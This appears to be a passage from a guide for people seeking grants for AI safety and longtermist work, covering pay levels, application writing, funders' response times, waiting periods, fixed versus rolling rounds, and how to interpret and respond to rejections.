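In the 11 months from May 2023, when money was tighter, the LTFF paid out 141 grants totaling $5.36 million (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). The average grant was about $38,000, slightly more than the $34,600 average in the year to March 2023. The higher funding bar evidently didn't make grants smaller on average, although these averages mix stipends with grants to organisations.

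A manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund called inconsistent grant sizes a known weakness and said the fund was working on a compensation policy. The manager also said that grantees who felt underpaid could ask for more without anyone holding it against them. The manager could recall only one grantee who had asked, and the fund quickly agreed that the original grant was too small and topped it up.

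### The dispute over pay levels

Some readers of the 2023 payout report thought the fund shouldn't compare grantees' pay with industry salaries. One said most of the individuals seemed to be doing academic research, and pointed to the University of California's salary scale. Another replied that professors also receive prestige and tenure, which a grant can't provide. Others noted that the scale covered ten campuses, many in cheaper places than Berkeley, and that professors can often earn extra from consulting. One Berkeley computer science professor earned more than $300,000, and a more junior one about $150,000.

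But most LTFF grantees were closer to graduate students, postdocs and early-career professors, so a senior professor's salary is a poor guide to what they should get. The fairest benchmark is what the person would earn in the job they would otherwise take. That means industry pay for someone choosing between a grant and a software job, but if the alternative is a postdoc, the fund may pay more than it needs to under the 70% rule.

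Commenters also argued about how location affects pay. One estimated that $150,000 a year could employ three top professors from Eastern European universities. Another was confident that a top professor who wanted $50,000 a year for AI safety work would get it immediately, but said such people weren't applying. A sceptic objected that pay has to compete with other job offers as well as cover living costs. Housing around Dallas and Fort Worth costs a third to a fifth of what it does in the San Francisco Bay Area, yet people there can find jobs that pay well over $150,000. The first commenter replied that such jobs are rare in Eastern Europe.

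The LTFF's method already adjusted for location by using local industry pay, so a researcher in Bucharest could be paid far less than one in London for the same work. That is good value for a funder, but a researcher who could work remotely for a foreign company should use that company's pay as the comparison. Legal restrictions also limit funders' access to lower-cost researchers. BlueDot, for example, can't send money to India or China.

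The starkest comparison came from someone at a health organisation in Uganda, who otherwise praised the payout report. They said that one person's work on AI safety for six months cost $100,000, which could treat more than 50,000 patients in rural Uganda. They attributed this to a difference between branches of effective altruism, and their comparison is mainly an argument about whether to fund AI safety at all. Lower stipends would not have sent the LTFF's money to Uganda, because its donors had given to improve the long-term future. The fund could have supported more projects of the same kind, provided that enough good people still accepted the grants. Parikh expected some to leave for industry instead, but he did not estimate how many.

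## Submitting the application and acting on the answer

Grantmakers tell applicants to write quickly and sort out the details later, which is good advice for filling in the form. Applicants also need to plan how they will live while they wait, since an answer may take months, and what they will do if they are refused, since a refusal may not come with reasons.

### Writing the application

Michael Aird thinks applicants should focus on planning the project, not on polishing the form, which takes about two hours. EA Funds sometimes gave grants for planning, so someone with only a rough idea could ask for a few weeks' pay to work out the details before making a larger application. People who say they will apply "later" often keep putting it off, so one suggestion is to start a draft immediately, even if they plan to finish it another day.

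Lightcone Commons requires only four sections: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and logistical details. These sections also make a reasonable outline for the first draft of an application to any funder.

Aird encouraged people to apply before they had settled everything, as long as they said so. An applicant can write that part of the plan is still rough and offer to explain more. If the plan depends on something unknown, they can list the possible outcomes and how they would respond to each. For example, a researcher might write that if the first month's experiments fail, they will try a smaller model, and if that fails too, they will publish the negative result.

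This works only if the funder has time to talk. *When in doubt, apply* warns that funders outside effective altruism often have much less back-and-forth with applicants, and suggests asking people who have applied to them before. Time is also short within the field. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, Zvi Mowshowitz and the other evaluators were each supposed to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications that had passed a first filter, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz usually spent longer, sometimes several times longer, but few evaluators could have written to every applicant whose proposal had an unclear paragraph. Applicants can still skip the polishing, but they should make sure a hurried stranger would understand the main point.

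They also have to show that they can do the work. JJ Hepburn, who ran AI Safety Support and often applied for grants, thinks job applicants are usually rejected because they didn't demonstrate a required ability, whether or not they had it. Hepburn thinks it is hard to write flattering things about yourself and suggests that applicants pair up and write about each other.

#### Deadlines and other funders

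An applicant with a deadline should give the date and explain what happens if they miss it. In 2021 Aird expected EA Funds to decide urgent cases within about two weeks, unless the stakes were high or the decision was close. By 2023 the LTFF could no longer do this reliably, as Asya Bergal admitted in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Stating a deadline may speed up the decision, but relying on that is risky.

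Aird also advised applying to every suitable funder and telling each one about the others. Open Philanthropy approved one EA Infrastructure Fund grantee for a different amount, and the two funders agreed who would pay for what. But each funder may wait for the other, which *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (2023) calls "donor-chicken" and blames for further delays. Applicants can reduce this risk by saying what they would do with partial funding, so that no funder's money depends on another's decision.

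Forms often ask whether the funder may share the application, and agreeing can save a lot of work. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, applicants who had agreed did not have to submit a new application to Lightcone Commons.

Someone who wants to offer a cheaper and a more expensive version of a project should put both in one application. Lightcone Commons asks people on its application page not to submit mutually exclusive applications, because different funders might each pay for one.

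#### When to ask first

Contacting a grantmaker first makes sense if the answer would determine whether to apply, such as when the applicant lives in a country the funder can't pay or has a project at the edge of its remit. The Transformative AI Fund publishes an address for its managers. Aird thought people with most other questions could simply apply. He had noticed that some were happy to send a manager a rough document but did not feel ready to fill in the form, although a rough application would have served the same purpose.

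### Waiting for an answer

The LTFF's median response time was 29 days, but some applicants waited far longer, so the median was a poor guide to any one person's wait. Bergal gave a mean of 54 days across the fund's whole history, although she said that figure was very unstable. The gap between the mean and the median suggests that a few applications took many months.

EA Funds also posted quick figures covering all its funds. The median turnaround was 15 days for people who had applied in the previous 30 days and 20 days for those who had applied in the previous 90. The way these figures are calculated excludes the longest waits, since nobody who applied in the last 30 days could have waited more than 30 days.

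In mid-2023 even a good application could be delayed. The LTFF was unsure how much money it would raise, so it put on hold roughly the lowest-scoring 40% of the grants above its funding bar. Its managers wanted to make these grants and expected to make several after fundraising. But at least one applicant had not heard about the hold and only suspected that it affected them. Another had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over the next four months without a reply. After they described this publicly, the fund apologised for missing the emails and sent an explanation.

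EA Funds had also promised faster decisions than it could deliver. In 2021 it promised on its website to decide within six weeks, and typically in three. Applicants later complained that it still promised a decision within eight weeks when some were waiting much longer. The fund said in its defence that its mostly part-time managers had assessed more than 1,000 applications in 16 months and recommended about $13 million in grants. It doubted that setting more accurate expectations would have increased its impact by more than 10%. That may be true, but giving applicants a realistic date takes little effort and can prevent real harm to them.

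#### Response times in 2025 and 2026

EA Funds stopped making grants in June and July 2025 while it merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism. It said it would not process requests sent after 9 May until at least 1 August. In the discussion below *EA Funds grantmaking pause runs 1 June–31 July*, a prospective applicant said an earlier announcement had led them to expect that managers would keep evaluating applications during the pause. They asked whether they could apply in June and still get an answer by mid-August.

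Timetables for 2026 are clearer, including the one in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a $10 million call for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe.

| Funder | Timetable |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical call, 2025 | Reply to the outline within two weeks; decision on the full proposal within about two months |
| Lightcone Commons, 2026 | Answer about two months after each deadline; money within another month |
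| Astralis Foundation, autumn 2026 | First reply within four weeks; final decision within eight |
| Transformative AI Fund, since August 2026 | No target yet; first figures due by the end of 2026 |

These are plans, and there is little public evidence of how long applicants actually waited. Lightcone Commons aimed to announce its first grants by about 22 October. It had published the results by mid-November, so any delay was less than a month. EA Funds declined to set a target for its new fund until it was confident of meeting it, which is an improvement on the old promises.

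Lightcone Commons has a deadline every three months and makes decisions two months later, so the wait ranges from two to five months, depending on when a person applies. Someone who applies in early December 2026 has probably missed the January decisions and may not hear until late April. A few projects may get money sooner from direct grantors, people a funder allows to make grants on their own.

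#### Living through the wait

An applicant should keep their other income until the money is certain, which may be some time after their application is approved. Lightcone Commons warns that a successful applicant can still fail its final checks, and that payments abroad can take longer. A person who resigned on the day they applied, then waited five months for an answer and another month for payment, could use up $24,000 of savings if they spent $4,000 a month.

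Some jobs are hard to leave quickly. One EA Funds applicant treated patients and had to decide whether to stop accepting new ones before the fund had answered. A commenter thought dropping existing patients later would have been unethical, and that people feel obliged to start promptly once they have a grant. The applicant could have asked for a later start date. If winding down a practice takes three months, an applicant can propose starting the project three months after the funder confirms the grant.

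People who already live on a grant have the same problem when they need to renew it. Hepburn knew someone who had worked on a project for a year, applied for a second year and been refused without meeting a manager. Hepburn compared this to being fired by a stranger without severance pay. A grantee who may have to wait six months for new money should apply about halfway through a one-year grant.

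Every applicant should choose a date for following up with the funder when they apply. If no answer has come by then, it is usually better to send one reminder, try a different contact if nobody replies, and then go ahead with the backup plan as if the answer were no. Hepburn would instead withdraw the application the day after that date to end the uncertainty, but this gives up a chance of funding that takes no effort to keep.

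### Fixed deadlines or rolling applications

Hepburn thinks a predictable response time matters more than a fast one, so that an answer after 35 days when you expected 30 is worse than one after 85 days when you expected 90. Hepburn lost sleep over when to send another reminder to someone who might decide whether Hepburn still had a job. Dread of applying again was a core reason for closing AI Safety Support.

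Hepburn's remedy is fixed rounds. A fund would open to applicants and donors on the same day, close to both 90 days later, and announce its decisions on a date far enough away that it could hardly miss the deadline. The fund would compare projects with each other and publish how much money applicants had requested and how much it had granted. Applicants who missed out because money was short would then know the reason and when to try again. Hepburn had probably applied more often to the Survival and Flourishing Fund than to the LTFF, mainly because the former had deadlines.

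One reply was that many of the LTFF's most valuable grants needed a very quick decision, and that some applications took far longer to assess than others. A fixed round would delay the easy decisions and force the fund to reject promising projects it had not had time to understand. Hepburn accepted that quick funding was sometimes necessary, but thought a separate fund should provide it.

Hepburn's argument is stronger for people with rent to pay, provided they can get urgent money some other way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers "speculation grants", which one person can approve quickly. People who missed the fund's deadline of 22 April 2026 had to wait for the next round, but they could still receive one of these grants. An always-open fund suits a short project that can start at any time, especially if the applicant has a job while waiting.

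### What a rejection shows

In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 question session, the managers explained why they most often rejected applications. One manager said that most rejected applications, such as a request to fund a local recycling charity, had little to do with the long-term future. When Bergal rejected one of the others, it was usually because she didn't think the project would be valuable enough even if it went well. Less often, it was because she lacked evidence that the applicant would do it well. The table pairs some of her examples with ways an applicant might respond.

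| Reason for rejection | Possible response |
|---|---|
| The research question doesn't seem important | Explain what the answer would change, or choose another question |
| The method won't answer the question | Ask a researcher in the area to criticise the method |
| The real obstacle to solving the problem lies elsewhere | Talk to people working on the problem, then redesign the project |
| The intended readers won't like the writing | Test a draft on some of them |
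| The project needs exceptional execution, and the applicant has no track record or trusted referee | Do a small part of it first, or work with someone who can vouch for the result |
| Earlier research on similar topics was weak | Produce something better before asking again |
| Several people reported bad experiences with an applicant who wants to build up the community | Find out what went wrong; rewriting the proposal won't help |

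Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, said the LTFF had turned down experienced professionals and a professor with tens of thousands of citations, largely because their plans seemed designed for a goal other than the fund's. Many of these applications were excellent for the goals they pursued, so such a rejection is weak evidence of the applicant's ability.

The managers also disagreed with each other. Bergal said they funded many projects that at least one manager considered below the bar, so different managers might have rejected some of those and accepted others.

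A lack of funding can be even weaker evidence against a project when nobody has assessed it. In 2023 an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity, warned against concluding that a project was a poor use of money just because Open Philanthropy had not funded it. Its staff were extremely short of time, and only one person worked full-time on technical AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy had no open call for that kind of research, and only about 10% of the LTFF's better applicants had also applied to one of Open Philanthropy's programmes.

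A rejection is still evidence about a project's quality. Adam Gleave didn't know of any project that the LTFF had rejected and that later turned out to be really good, but he hadn't checked systematically and would have heard only about projects that someone else funded.

Other people can misread a rejection too. In an example Hepburn gave, a funder turns down a project partly because a better version might come along. Someone planning a better version hears about this, concludes that funders don't want such projects, and never applies. Anyone in that position should ask why the funder rejected the first one.

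### When to reapply and when to change the plan

An earlier rejection did not count against applicants at the LTFF. Someone asked whether a rejected applicant with new evidence would do worse than a first-time applicant with an identical proposal, and was told that the rejected applicant's chances would be equal or better. Aird suggested using any feedback from the funder. Without feedback, the applicant could treat the rejection as a reason to rethink, get comments from people less busy than grantmakers, and submit a new version.

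Reapplying makes most sense when something relevant has changed, such as when the applicant has a first result or a better method, or the funder has more money. Sending the same proposal to the same people a month later gives them no reason to change their minds.

Several rejections should worry an applicant less if the funders also turn down most strong projects. Suppose an applicant initially thinks their project has a 50% chance of being strong. The table shows how that estimate should fall after rejections if well-funded grantmakers accept 50% of strong projects and 5% of weak ones, while those short of money accept 20% and 2%. These acceptance rates are invented.

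| Rejections | Well-funded grantmakers | Grantmakers short of money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 45% |
| 2 | 22% | 40% |
| 3 | 13% | 35% |

Three rejections from well-funded grantmakers should therefore change the applicant's mind much more than three from grantmakers who have to turn down most good projects. The calculation also assumes that each grantmaker judges independently. Some former LTFF managers now assess applications for both the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons, so two rejections may reflect one person's opinion.

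If two funders make the same criticism, the applicant should change that part of the plan before applying again. If several suitable funders refuse without giving reasons, an outside opinion on the project is probably more useful than another application. An applicant whose ability funders repeatedly doubt has reason to look for a supervised job or training programme, where they can produce work that a funder can judge. Savings also limit how long an applicant can keep trying. Someone who needs three months to find a job should start looking while they still have more than three months' expenses left, even if they still believe in the project.
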